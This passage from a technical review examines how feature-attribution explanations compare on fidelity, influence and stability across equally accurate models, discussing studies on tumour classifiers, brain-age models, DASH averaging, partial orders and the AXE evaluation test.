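Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, compared influence with cross-model stability, using a network that classifies tumours into 33 types from the activity of 60,660 genes, with a test accuracy of 93.1%. For each tumour type, Grundy replaced the ten highest-ranked genes and recorded the fall in the classification margin, which is normally the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is in logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

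| Ranking of the genes | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient × input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Mean activity | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | under 1 |
| Random genes with matching activity | under 1 |

The trained network's output clearly depends on the genes that the first two methods ranked highest. But a ranking from an untrained network produced 70% of the fall that gradient × input did. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the gene's activity, so it favours very active genes even when the gradients are meaningless. The most active genes in a tumour are often specific to the tissue where it began, which probably makes them useful to the classifier. High activity alone isn't enough, since random genes with matching activity had almost no effect.

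Marker sets overlapped much less between networks with different initial weights. Their mean Jaccard index was 0.23, and it was 0.20 between networks with different configurations. For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.23 means that they share about 37% of their genes. That is far above chance, because two random sets of 100 genes would share a sixth of a gene on average, but most of the markers from one network would still be missing from another network's set.

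The correct attributions for $f$ and $g$ have high influence but low stability. Many genes are active in the same tissues, so each network could depend on a few that the others don't use. The networks could instead resemble $h$, each relying a little on many genes, so that small differences decide which genes reach the top of the list. An analyst could help settle this by taking one network's top genes and replacing their values in another network's input. The second network's margin would hardly fall if the networks are like $f$ and $g$, but if they are like $h$, it would fall about as much as when its own top genes are replaced.

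Neither of these measures tests whether the sizes of the scores are faithful, because doubling every score would leave the margins and the marker sets unchanged.

Grundy also examined a test that biologists often use, which checks whether the top genes are over-represented in known biological signatures. Gradient × input gave 54 significant associations, against an average of 14.9 for random genes with matching activity. But rankings by mean activity and by the untrained network's attributions also gave more associations than the random genes, and these associations fitted the right tissues. An explanation can therefore look biologically sensible even when it comes from an untrained network.

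### Reproducible claims and accurate claims

*XAI-REFINE* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared stability with fidelity for models that estimate a person's age from brain scans. Its system checks a model's explanations against the scientific literature and retrains the model where the two conflict, so the explanations must be both reproducible and accurate. The study used 1,297 scans from 613 people. Each scan recorded how strongly activity was linked between every pair of 81 brain regions, for a total of 3,240 connections.

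For each type of model, they trained five versions with different seeds and selected the 1% of connections with the highest average attributions. If at least four versions agreed on a connection's direction, it became a claim, for example that strengthening this connection raises the predicted age. Qiao and colleagues then fixed the claims and tested them on new people and newly trained models, using two scores:

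- *Confirmation* is the share of claims for which the connection is again among the top 5% and has the same direction.
- *Faithfulness* is a test of fidelity. They raised and lowered the connection by 0.02 and counted how often the predicted age moved in the claimed direction.

| Type of model | Confirmation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (linear) | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.13 |
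| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Brain Network Transformer | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| BioBGT (a graph transformer) | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| TransformerConv (a graph network) | 0.41 | 0.84 |

XGBoost's explanations appear perfectly reproducible, but their faithfulness score of 0.13 probably understates how accurate they are. A tree-based model's output changes in steps, and a change of 0.02 in one connection will often cross no threshold. The predicted age then stays the same, which counts as a failure. If the predictions had moved in random directions, faithfulness would have been about 0.5, so the much lower score suggests that in most cases they didn't move at all.

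Some of the perfect confirmation scores are equally uninformative. The elastic net and two other classical models gave identical results for every seed, so retraining them probably just reproduced the originals. The claims about these models were therefore tested on new people but not on different models.

The rank correlation between the two measures' scores is 0.34 across all 15 types of model. Among the ten neural networks, which avoid both of these problems, it is 0.53. But one network scored zero on both measures, and without it the correlation falls to 0.35. With so few models, these figures are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

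A claim can fail one test and pass the other. For TransformerConv, fewer than half of the claims were confirmed, but most of the responses were in the claimed direction. This can happen when a connection drops out of the top 5% in a new model but its effect keeps the same sign, especially if the model relies on many connections to a similar degree.

Confirmation and faithfulness scores rose together when Qiao and colleagues changed how they selected claims. Claims from a single training run scored 0.11 for confirmation and 0.61 for faithfulness. Combining several runs raised these scores to 0.45 and 0.77. The full procedure, which also discards claims that fail checks of reproducibility or fidelity, raised them to 0.65 and 0.85. Claims that recur across training runs are more likely to pass a fidelity test.

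However, some of this agreement follows from the design of Qiao and colleagues' study. A fidelity test would normally use the model that the explanation describes, but they tested the claims on independently trained models. Raising $x_1$ raises the output of $f$ but doesn't affect $g$, so a correct claim about $f$ would fail if tested on $g$. Their faithfulness score therefore partly measures cross-model stability. Fel and colleagues tested fidelity on the explained network and found that fidelity hardly changed when damage to the networks reduced stability.

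This comparison does not include influence, because faithfulness records only whether the predicted age rises or falls, so a change of a day counts the same as a change of a year.

### Influence and repeatability

A deletion test can also give a good score to rankings that change completely from one run to the next. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) report an example in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, which studies uncertainty attributions. These score how much each feature contributes to a model's uncertainty rather than to its prediction. The researchers ran a network many times, switching off random units or weights each time, and explained every prediction with an ordinary attribution method. A feature's uncertainty attribution is the variance of its scores across these predictions.

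Schiller and colleagues applied eight metrics to a table of wine measurements and to images of handwritten digits, with 100 test examples from each of five cross-validation folds. One metric was a deletion test that tracked the network's uncertainty as features were replaced. Another, repeatability, compared explanations of the same input computed with different seeds. They listed repeatability under "consistency", a heading that also covers agreement between different models with the same outputs, but they didn't compare models. Their study therefore compares influence with estimator noise and input stability, but not with stability across models.

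The table shows part of the results for the wine data, with random units switched off.

| Measure | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (low is good) | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Repeatability: rank correlation | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Repeatability: cosine similarity | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Sensitivity to small input changes (low is good) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
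| Complexity (low means concentrated scores) | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |

SHAP's rankings from different runs had a rank correlation of only 0.005, but its deletion area was only 9% larger than integrated gradients'. A ranking that changes completely from run to run can contain very little information about the input, so SHAP's area is probably close to what a random order would get. If so, integrated gradients was only slightly better than random on this test, even though its rankings were highly repeatable.

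The deletion test may be poor at measuring influence on uncertainty. Networks tend to be less certain about inputs unlike their training data, so removing a feature that causes uncertainty may add new uncertainty, as Schiller and colleagues point out.

The complexity scores help explain why SHAP did badly on one measure of repeatability and well on the other. Complexity is the entropy of the attribution scores, and with 11 features it can't exceed $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$. SHAP's value of 2.378 means its attribution scores were nearly equal. One likely reason is that SHAP's own sampling noise added a similar amount of variance to every feature. Nearly equal scores have a high cosine similarity even when their order changes. This may also be why SHAP appeared the least sensitive to small changes in the input, although Schiller and colleagues warn that a few extreme examples dominated the averages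 for that measure.

Schiller and colleagues also designed two metrics for a single property, how reliably added uncertainty shows up in the attributions. On the wine data, the correlations between the two metrics ranged from −0.11 to 0.09. The researchers conclude that each metric captures a different aspect of the property. That may be right, but if two metrics designed for one property can be this weakly correlated, a low correlation between influence and stability would not be enough to show that they are separate properties.

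### All three measures on one set of models

Only one of the four studies covers all three measures. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on models with similar accuracy, although they present the work as a study of faithfulness. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers check for an expected relationship between a program's outputs when nobody knows the correct output. Here, for example, shifting a feature with a high score should change the prediction more than shifting one with a low score.

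Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets, Californian house prices (8 features) and wine quality (11 features). They kept the models whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 boosted-tree models for the housing data and 27 models for the wine data, a mix of boosted trees and forests. They then explained 50 test inputs with both methods and shifted each feature by the same amount.

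| Measure | Housing: SHAP | Housing: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and output changes | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Top feature fails to have more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Top two scores out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |

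The first three rows concern fidelity and the last concerns cross-model stability. To measure influence, they removed features from the highest score to the lowest, then in the opposite order, and subtracted the average fall for the second order from that for the first. For SHAP, this difference ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across the housing models and from 0.27 to 0.36 across the wine models. Both ranges are positive, so SHAP's highest-ranked features had more effect than its lowest-ranked ones. The two ranges are not comparable, because the first is in units of house price and the second is in points of wine quality.

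On the housing data, fidelity and stability favoured the same method. LIME's scores matched the changes in output better than SHAP's, and its top feature varied less between models. On the wine data, LIME's explanations were very stable when measured by their top feature, but not very accurate. The top feature was almost always the same for every pair of models, but the rankings had a correlation of only 0.313 with the changes in output. In a fifth of cases, shifting the top feature changed the prediction no more than shifting the bottom one.

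The two properties also changed differently between datasets. The rank correlation fell by more than half from the housing data to the wine data for both SHAP and LIME. The share of pairs with different top features rose only from 10% to 12% for SHAP and fell for LIME.

Spieker and colleagues caution that LIME's stability doesn't prove the models use the same features. One feature may dominate in all of them, or LIME may highlight the same feature however the models differ. A random-attribution control can't distinguish these explanations, because random scores would disagree between models under both. A better check would be whether LIME gives different explanations for models known to rely on different features, such as $f$ and $g$.

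The stability figures for both methods also call for caution. The 16 housing models may consist of four kinds of boosted tree, each trained with four seeds. In that case, 24 of the 120 pairs differ only in their seed, which can have very little effect on boosted trees. The measure also uses only the top feature, so two explanations that agree on that feature but disagree about all the others count as the same.

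The fidelity tests may be unfair to SHAP. They shift every feature by the same amount, which measures slopes, whereas SHAP scores measure contributions, which can be near zero for a feature at its average value. The models' outputs are also stepped, so a shift that crosses no threshold has no effect. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the size of the shift, which they chose from preliminary experiments.

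One of their tests connects stability with fidelity. When two models had different top features, they checked whether each model's response to the features matched its own explanation. $f$ and $g$ would pass this check because $f$ responds only to $x_1$ and $g$ only to $x_2$. On the housing data, the check failed for 76% of such pairs with SHAP and 72% with LIME. On the wine data, it failed for 66% with SHAP, and LIME produced too few disagreements to test.

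These failure rates are close to chance. A pair passes only if both models pass, so if each model had an independent 50% chance of passing, about 75% of pairs would fail. Spieker and colleagues infer that many of the differences between explanations come from the explanation method rather than the models.

However, they describe the check in two ways, which can give different results. One version requires each model to respond more to its own top feature than the other model does. The other requires each model to respond more to its own top feature than to the other model's top feature. Take the models $5x_1 + 4x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, with correct scores of $(5, 4)$ and $(1, 2)$. They pass the second version, since 5 exceeds 4 and 2 exceeds 1. They fail the first version because $5x_1 + 4x_2$ responds more strongly to both features, so even perfectly accurate explanations can fail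 it.

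## Can one ranking be faithful to every model and stable across them?

No single ranking can match every model if two of the models put the same two features in opposite orders. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem and tried to work out when it applies. The theorem concerns global scores. Let $\varphi_j(f) \ge 0$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its mean absolute SHAP value over a dataset, and write $j \succ k$ when a ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$. They define three properties:

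- *Faithful*: a ranking is faithful to $f$ if $j \succ k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for all models.
- *Complete*: for any two features, either $j \succ k$ or $k \succ j$, so there are no ties.

The theorem assumes what they call the Rashomon property. For any two features $j$ and $k$ in the same correlated group, there is a model $f$ that scores $j$ higher and a model $f'$ that scores $k$ higher. No ranking can then be faithful to every model, stable and complete. The proof takes four steps:

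1. Choose two features $j$ and $k$ from one group, and two models $f$ and $f'$ that score them in opposite orders.
2. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other. Suppose that $j \succ k$.
3. A stable ranking is the same for every model, so $j \succ k$ also holds for $f'$.
4. But $f'$ scores $k$ higher, so a ranking faithful to $f'$ must have $k \succ j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking has $k \succ j$ instead, it contradicts $f$ in the same way.

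Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs by computer.

### What the theorem rules out

The proof doesn't need completeness. Faithfulness to $f$ requires $j \succ k$ and faithfulness to $f'$ requires $k \succ j$, and a single ranking can't satisfy both. Allowing ties doesn't help, because under this definition a tie is unfaithful to any model that scores the two features differently. Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem as "pick two", which is right only under a weaker definition, where a faithful ranking may leave a pair unordered but must never reverse the model's order. Under that definition, a ranking with ties can be both faithful and stable, so the contradiction arises only if completeness is also required.

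"Stable" also has a stricter meaning here, perfect agreement, whereas most measurements of cross-model stability treat it as a matter of degree. If two boosted-tree models favour different features in a group of $m$, out of $P$ features, Caraker and colleagues show that under their assumptions the rank correlation between the models is at most $1 - 3m^2/(P^3 - P)$. With 20 features in groups of five, that limit is 0.99. The theorem therefore rules out perfect agreement but allows agreement that most researchers would call excellent. How much this matters in practice depends on how often good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, and on whether the pair is near the top of the ranking.

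An earlier paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), proves a limit on explanations of a single model. For moderately rich classes of models, methods that are linear and whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem by Caraker and colleagues, by contrast, applies even if every model's SHAP scores are exactly right.

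In an appendix, they compare their theorem with Arrow's theorem on voting and acknowledge that requiring one constant ranking makes their version "trivially impossible". Most of the substance is therefore in showing when good models rank features in opposite orders.

### When good models disagree

Their main argument uses symmetry. Suppose that swapping two features, $j$ and $k$, leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged, as it would for two equally good measurements of the same quantity. If a model $f$ scores $j$ above $k$, we can build a second model $f'$ that swaps the two features' values before passing them to $f$. Then $f'$ has the same average error as $f$, but with the scores of $j$ and $k$ swapped. If the training procedure treats the features alike and their scores are never equal, each order occurs half the time.

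Caraker and colleagues say that features with zero correlation escape the theorem, but this argument never uses correlation and works equally well for independent features. Correlation affects how unequal the scores can be without much loss of accuracy. Suppose the outcome is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, where each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is $\rho$. A model with weights $1 + \delta$ and $1 - \delta$ has an extra mean squared error of

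$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2 (x_1 - x_2)^2\big] = 2\delta^2(1 - \rho).$$

Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 add 0.5 to the error if the features are independent, 0.05 if their correlation is 0.9, and nothing if they are identical. When features are strongly correlated, the Rashomon set can therefore include models with very different explanations.

Correlated features can still have a stable order if one matters clearly more than the other. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of breast tumours. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area", which both describe the largest cell nuclei, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped in only 2%. In loan data from Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none had an unstable order.

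It is unclear how much two features' true effects must differ for their order to be stable across models. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order flipped 48% of the time when the true effects differed by 0.2. In another simulation in the same paper, with the same correlation and difference, it never flipped.

### How uneven the scores become in boosted trees

Gradient boosting trains decision trees one after another, each on the errors that the earlier trees left. If the first tree splits on income, it uses up much of the signal that income shares with savings, and Caraker and colleagues argue that this gives income a lasting advantage. They call income the first mover. They assume that over $T$ trees the first mover gets $T/(2 - \rho^2)$ splits, that every other feature in its group gets $(1 - \rho^2)T/(2 - \rho^2)$, and that a feature's importance is proportional to its number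 of splits. The ratio of the two scores is then

$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{first}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}} = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The Lean proof confirms that this ratio follows from the assumed split counts, but not that boosted trees produce those counts. This assumption was tested by training XGBoost models on ten features in two groups of five, with 30 seeds for each setting. The table compares the predicted ratio of split counts with the ratios measured for trees of different depths.

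| Correlation | Theory | One split (stumps) | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

The theory predicts far too high a ratio for strongly correlated features. It assumes that the first mover's splits capture all of its signal, but a single split on a normally distributed feature captures at most $2/\pi$ of its variance, about 64%. Caraker and colleagues therefore change the ratio to $1/(1 - \alpha\rho^2)$ and estimate $\alpha$ as 0.60 for stumps. This gives 1.95 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. It also caps the ratio at $1/(1 - 0.6) = 2.5$, whereas the original formula grows without limit. The corrected formula doesn't fit the deepest trees,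 whose ratio is above 2 even at a correlation of 0.3.

The ranking can flip between models even when the ratio is modest. This happens if income is 1.3 times as important as savings in one model and savings is 1.3 times as important as income in the next.

### A survey of 77 datasets

To find out how common such reversals are, Caraker and colleagues took 77 public datasets from the OpenML CC-18 benchmark suite and the scikit-learn library. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each dataset, using different seeds and random subsets of the rows and columns, and computed mean absolute SHAP values on the same examples for all 20. They checked every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. A pair counted as unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%) disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher, and a dataset counted as unstable if it had at least one such pair.

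By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 or more. In a repeat of the test on eight datasets with three different XGBoost configurations, between 50% and 75% were unstable.

The survey didn't test whether the "most important feature" changes, although the paper's introduction describes the 68% as the share of datasets in which it does. A dataset could count as unstable because two correlated features near the bottom of the ranking swapped places. Caraker and colleagues came closer to testing changes in the top feature with a simulated lending experiment in the same paper. They trained a model 25 times on five correlated income features and three others, and the top reason for rejection depended on the model for 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants.

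They also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models will often miss an unstable pair. If 10% of all possible models would reverse a pair, the survey has only a 32% chance of detecting it. At 15%, the chance is about 60%. But the test can also produce false alarms, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 68%. A pair that only 5% of models would reverse has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs were independent. Datasets with many features usually have many correlated pairs, which may explain part of the jump from 35% to 93%.

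### Averaging over many models

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages the scores of $M$ independently trained models:

$$\bar\varphi_j = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\varphi_j(f_i).$$

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, a companion paper by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), gives the full procedure. The procedure trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, keeps those that perform nearly as well as the best, and selects up to 30 that rely on different features. This version averages the signed SHAP values for each input before computing global importance, so positive and negative scores can cancel out.

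Averaging across models makes rankings more repeatable. In a simulation with 50 features in groups of five and a correlation of 0.9, the rank correlation between repetitions was 0.958 for the best of 30 tuned models and 0.977 for DASH. On the breast cancer data, where only the models changed between repetitions, the rank correlation was 0.376 for the best model and 0.925 for DASH. Averaging models trained with different seeds did as well as DASH in the simulation and reached 0.862 on the breast cancer data. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging rather than from selecting diverse models.

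The evidence that first movers cause the instability is weaker. A single model with about 15,000 trees was the least stable in the simulation, as the theory predicts. But this was also true when the features were uncorrelated, and the model predicted less accurately than the others, so a first-mover advantage among correlated features can't be the whole explanation.

Averaging also leaves much of the variation that comes from the training data. Caraker and colleagues trained models on every combination of seven simulated datasets and seven seeds. DASH reduced the variation between model seeds by 86%, but the variation between datasets by only 31%. Another lender with a different sample of applicants could still get a different ranking.

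In theory, DASH gives up completeness by reporting ties between symmetric features, but the features' averages are exactly equal only under special conditions. One condition is that each feature in a group must be the first mover in the same number of models. This is impossible for a pair of features and 25 models, and for a group of five it would happen by chance in about one in every 500 ensembles of 25 models. Otherwise, the averages differ slightly and produce a complete ranking. If two features are symmetric, two ensembles without ties will rank them in opposite orders half the time, however many models each contains.

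DASH therefore needs a separate rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues use the test statistic

$$Z_{jk} = \sqrt{M}\,\frac{|\bar\varphi_j - \bar\varphi_k|}{s_{jk}}.$$

Here $s_{jk}$ is the standard deviation across models of the difference between the two scores. They treat a pair as tied if $Z_{jk}$ is below 1.96. They say that above this value single models should reverse the order at most about 2.5% of the time, but this confuses uncertainty in the average with variation among individual models. With 25 models, a $Z_{jk}$ of 1.96 means that the average difference is only 0.39 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, about 35% of single models will rank the pair in the opposite order.

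A pair of features can also need many more models than the recommended 25, which is enough to bring the flip rate below 1% according to the paper's summary. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 44.8% with one model, 29.8% with 25 and zero with 50. The last figure had to be zero, because there were only 50 models to draw from and so only one possible ensemble of 50. This pair needs about 120 models to bring the flip rate down to 5%, according to Caraker and colleagues' own formula.

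### Is a tie faithful?

Caraker and colleagues say that DASH has zero unfaithfulness for symmetric features. This depends on a second definition, which counts a ranking as unfaithful only when it orders two features the opposite way from a model. A tie doesn't order them, so it never counts as unfaithful. Under the definition in their theorem, a tie is unfaithful to every model that scores the two features differently. It therefore does worse than an arbitrary fixed order, which is faithful to about half of those models.

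The second definition is reasonable for someone who wants to avoid false statements, but an explanation that ranked no feature above another would have zero unfaithfulness. The score is informative only alongside a measure of how many pairs the explanation ranks.

DASH's zero unfaithfulness also doesn't extend to the pairs it ranks. Across all 50 models, worst perimeter had an average score of 0.940 and worst area 0.901, so DASH ranked worst perimeter higher. At the signal-to-noise ratio that Caraker and colleagues estimate for this pair, about 44% of single models would contradict DASH by putting worst area first. They prove that DASH is the most efficient unbiased way to estimate average importance, but an accurate average can still misdescribe many of the models. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Leo Breiman's work on the Rashomon effect, makes a related point about causes in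 the world. It argues that averaging helps stability, but that averaging contradictory causal models that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right answer.

### Reporting agreement or a range

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, avoid contradicting any good model by reporting only what all of them agree on. For a single prediction, they first discard features whose scores are positive in some models and negative in others. They then say that feature $i$ is no more important than feature $j$ only if

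$$|\phi_i(h, x)| \le |\phi_j(h, x)| \quad \text{for every model } h \text{ in the Rashomon set}.$$

The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of features unranked. It satisfies the weaker definition of faithfulness because it is stable and never contradicts a model in the set.

They illustrate the method with five neural networks trained on simulated data in which features $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. The average SHAP score was higher for $x_2$ (4.65) than for $x_1$ (3.90), because $x_2$ scored higher in four of the five networks. In the fifth, $x_1$ scored higher, and that network had the second-lowest test error, so there was no good reason to discount it. The partial order did not rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ against each other but put both above $x_3$, because both scored higher than $x_3$ in all five networks.

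Laberge and colleagues prove that any comparison in their partial order also holds in the averaged ranking, provided the Rashomon set includes all the averaged models. The partial order is therefore more cautious, and it can be too cautious. A single unusual model can remove a comparison, so fewer comparisons remain as the error tolerance $\epsilon$ grows. They suggest plotting this decline and choosing a tolerance at which a small increase would change little. Their exact methods cover additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For other models, a researcher would usually have to train a sample, and a model outside the sample might contradict the resulting order.

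Another option is to report how much each feature's importance varies across models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines model class reliance as the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all models that perform well. A model's reliance on a feature is how much scrambling the feature's values increases the model's error. If the lowest value is well above zero, every model that performs well relies on the feature, and if the highest is near zero, none relies on it much.

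Suppose income, savings and credit history have scores of $(5, 4, 1)$, $(6, 3, 1)$ and $(4, 5, 1)$ in three good models. The table shows the three kinds of summary for these scores.

| Summary | Result | What it says about the order |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $(5, 4, 1)$ | income, then savings, then history |
| Partial order | no scores | income and savings both above history |
| Range | 4–6, 3–5 and 1 | income and savings overlap, both above history |

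The average contradicts the third model, while the partial order and the ranges do not. But ranges can overlap even when the models agree on the order. If the second and third models had instead scored the features $(6, 5, 1)$ and $(4, 3, 1)$, all three models would rank income first, and a partial order would show this, but the ranges for income and savings would still overlap.

None of these summaries by itself accounts for variation in the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), Donnelly and colleagues found that both the size of the Rashomon set and model class reliance can change when a researcher resamples the same dataset. Their method draws many bootstrap samples, finds the good models for each, and computes each feature's importance in all of them. This gives a distribution for each feature, which a researcher can summarize with an average and an interquartile range.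 In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin and colleagues recommend this approach because replacing even one observation can change an importance estimate. The method accounts for variation that DASH leaves in place, but it describes how useful a feature is across many models and samples, not how one lender's model uses it.

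## Is disagreement between models a fault of the explanation?

When income and savings are equal for every applicant, the lender's models $f = 4x_1$, $g = 4x_2$ and $h = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ give everyone the same score. Their correct attributions for the applicant $(1, 1)$ still differ: $(4, 0)$, $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$. Some researchers would consider this disagreement a fault of the attribution method, while others would consider it a strength because the three models use different features.

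### The case for calling it a fault

People often explain a model to learn about the subject of its data. A biologist who ranks genes with a tumour classifier wants to know about tumours, and any equally accurate network would serve that purpose. If another random seed would have produced a different list of genes, the list can't support a general claim about the disease. The statistician Leo Breiman, who coined the term "Rashomon effect", made a similar objection. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about how nature works. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a method should find the same mechanisms in repeated runs, because otherwise its findings may be noise.

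In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identified a stronger version of this view in research on language processing. They found that many fidelity tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way (the "Model Assumption"). Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for even one pair of models that make the same decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), for example, trained models to copy another model's predictions while giving different explanations.

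Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumption is true. They also think pass-or-fail verdicts are unproductive, because every explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong somewhere, so they would rather measure degrees of fidelity.

If "the same predictions" means the same predictions for every applicant in the data, $f$ and $g$ are a counterexample to the assumption. The biologist's objection doesn't depend on that assumption, because an unstable list of genes is a poor basis for claims about tumours even if it describes its own network perfectly. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a perfectly faithful explanation still describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The mistake is then to treat an explanation of one model as a fact about the task. For example, the scores $(4, 0)$ are correct for $f$, and the error is presenting them as a fact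 about borrowers.

### The case for calling it information

Suppose two lenders' models are equally accurate, but one uses race and the other uses repayment history. An auditor needs an explanation method that gives different results for the two. A method that gave the same explanation for both would be perfectly stable across models but would hide this difference.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) use the term model relativism for the principle that a measure of explanation quality should not always favour an unchanged explanation when the model changes. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) strengthen this principle. If two models make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms, the measure should reward explanations that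 reflect the difference.

Comparing explanations with a fixed answer key violates this principle. If the key for a photograph is the outline of the dog, an explanation that highlights the dog gets the best score for every model, even one that recognises dogs by their leads.

Another principle is on-manifold evaluation. Rawal and colleagues hold that the explanation of a real input should not depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs. Deletion tests and many attribution methods violate this principle because they alter features one at a time, which can produce unrealistic inputs.

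### The AXE test

Rawal and colleagues designed a test called AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation) to satisfy both principles. It measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's decisions on real data:

1. Take one input and the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores in its explanation.
2. Find the $k$ examples in the dataset that are closest to the input on those features, ignoring all the others.
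3. Predict the model's decision for the input from the decisions it made for those neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every input, and report how often the prediction was right.

Their illustration has two features and four clusters of points, centred on $(2, 2)$, $(-2, 2)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, -2)$. The model outputs 1 if $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For the input $(2, 2)$, if the explanation ranks $x_1$ first, the nearest neighbours come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always outputs 1, so the prediction is correct. If the explanation ranks $x_2$ first, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters. The model outputs 0 for about half of them, so the prediction is little better than chance.

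A test of influence can miss this difference. The Prediction Gap on Important features (PGI) is the average change in output when an analyst makes random changes to the top features. At $(2, 2)$, small changes to either feature leave the output at 1, so both explanations get a PGI of zero. Changes large enough to cross $x_1 = 0$ often produce inputs outside the four clusters.

The main experiment concerns fairwashing, or making a discriminatory model look fair. Rawal and colleagues used an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The altered models base their decisions about real people on race or gender alone. When an input looks like the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP generates, the models switch to an irrelevant "foil" feature, so LIME or SHAP reports the foil as the most important.

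Rawal and colleagues tested ten such models, built from one lending dataset and two criminal-justice datasets. For each model, they checked whether explanations that ranked the protected feature first scored higher than those that ranked a foil first. AXE passed this test for all ten models, with scores of 0.96 to 1.00 for the correct explanations and 0.68 to 0.77 for the foils. PGI failed for three models, and a companion measure, which alters the unimportant features and gives higher scores when the output changes less, failed for seven. Both measures can fail because altering the input can trigger the same switch that fools LIME and SHAP.

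AXE is seriously limited as a test of model relativism, though, because it uses only the dataset, the explanation and the model's decisions on that dataset. If two models make the same decisions for everyone in the data, any given explanation must get the same AXE score for both. For $f$ and $g$, income and savings would score equally well, so swapping the two explanations would not change the scores. AXE does respond to changes in a model's decisions, but the 2026 version of the principle is about models that make similar decisions in different ways.

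The same limitation affects audits. If postcode predicted race perfectly, AXE would score an explanation that attributes a decision to postcode the same as one that attributes it to race. The foils in the experiment were easier to reject because they predicted the models' decisions poorly.

The algorithm as printed also includes the input among its own neighbours. Unless the code excludes the input, every explanation would get a perfect score when $k = 1$ and the features rarely repeat a value.

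The two principles can also conflict. $f$ and $g$ differ in output only for applicants unlike any in the data, which suggests that their explanations should be the same, but they use different features, which suggests the opposite. Rawal and colleagues avoid the conflict in the fairwashing experiment because they know that the altered models use the protected feature for every real person. An auditor usually doesn't know this, and would have to try unrealistic inputs to find out.

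### When must two models get the same explanation?

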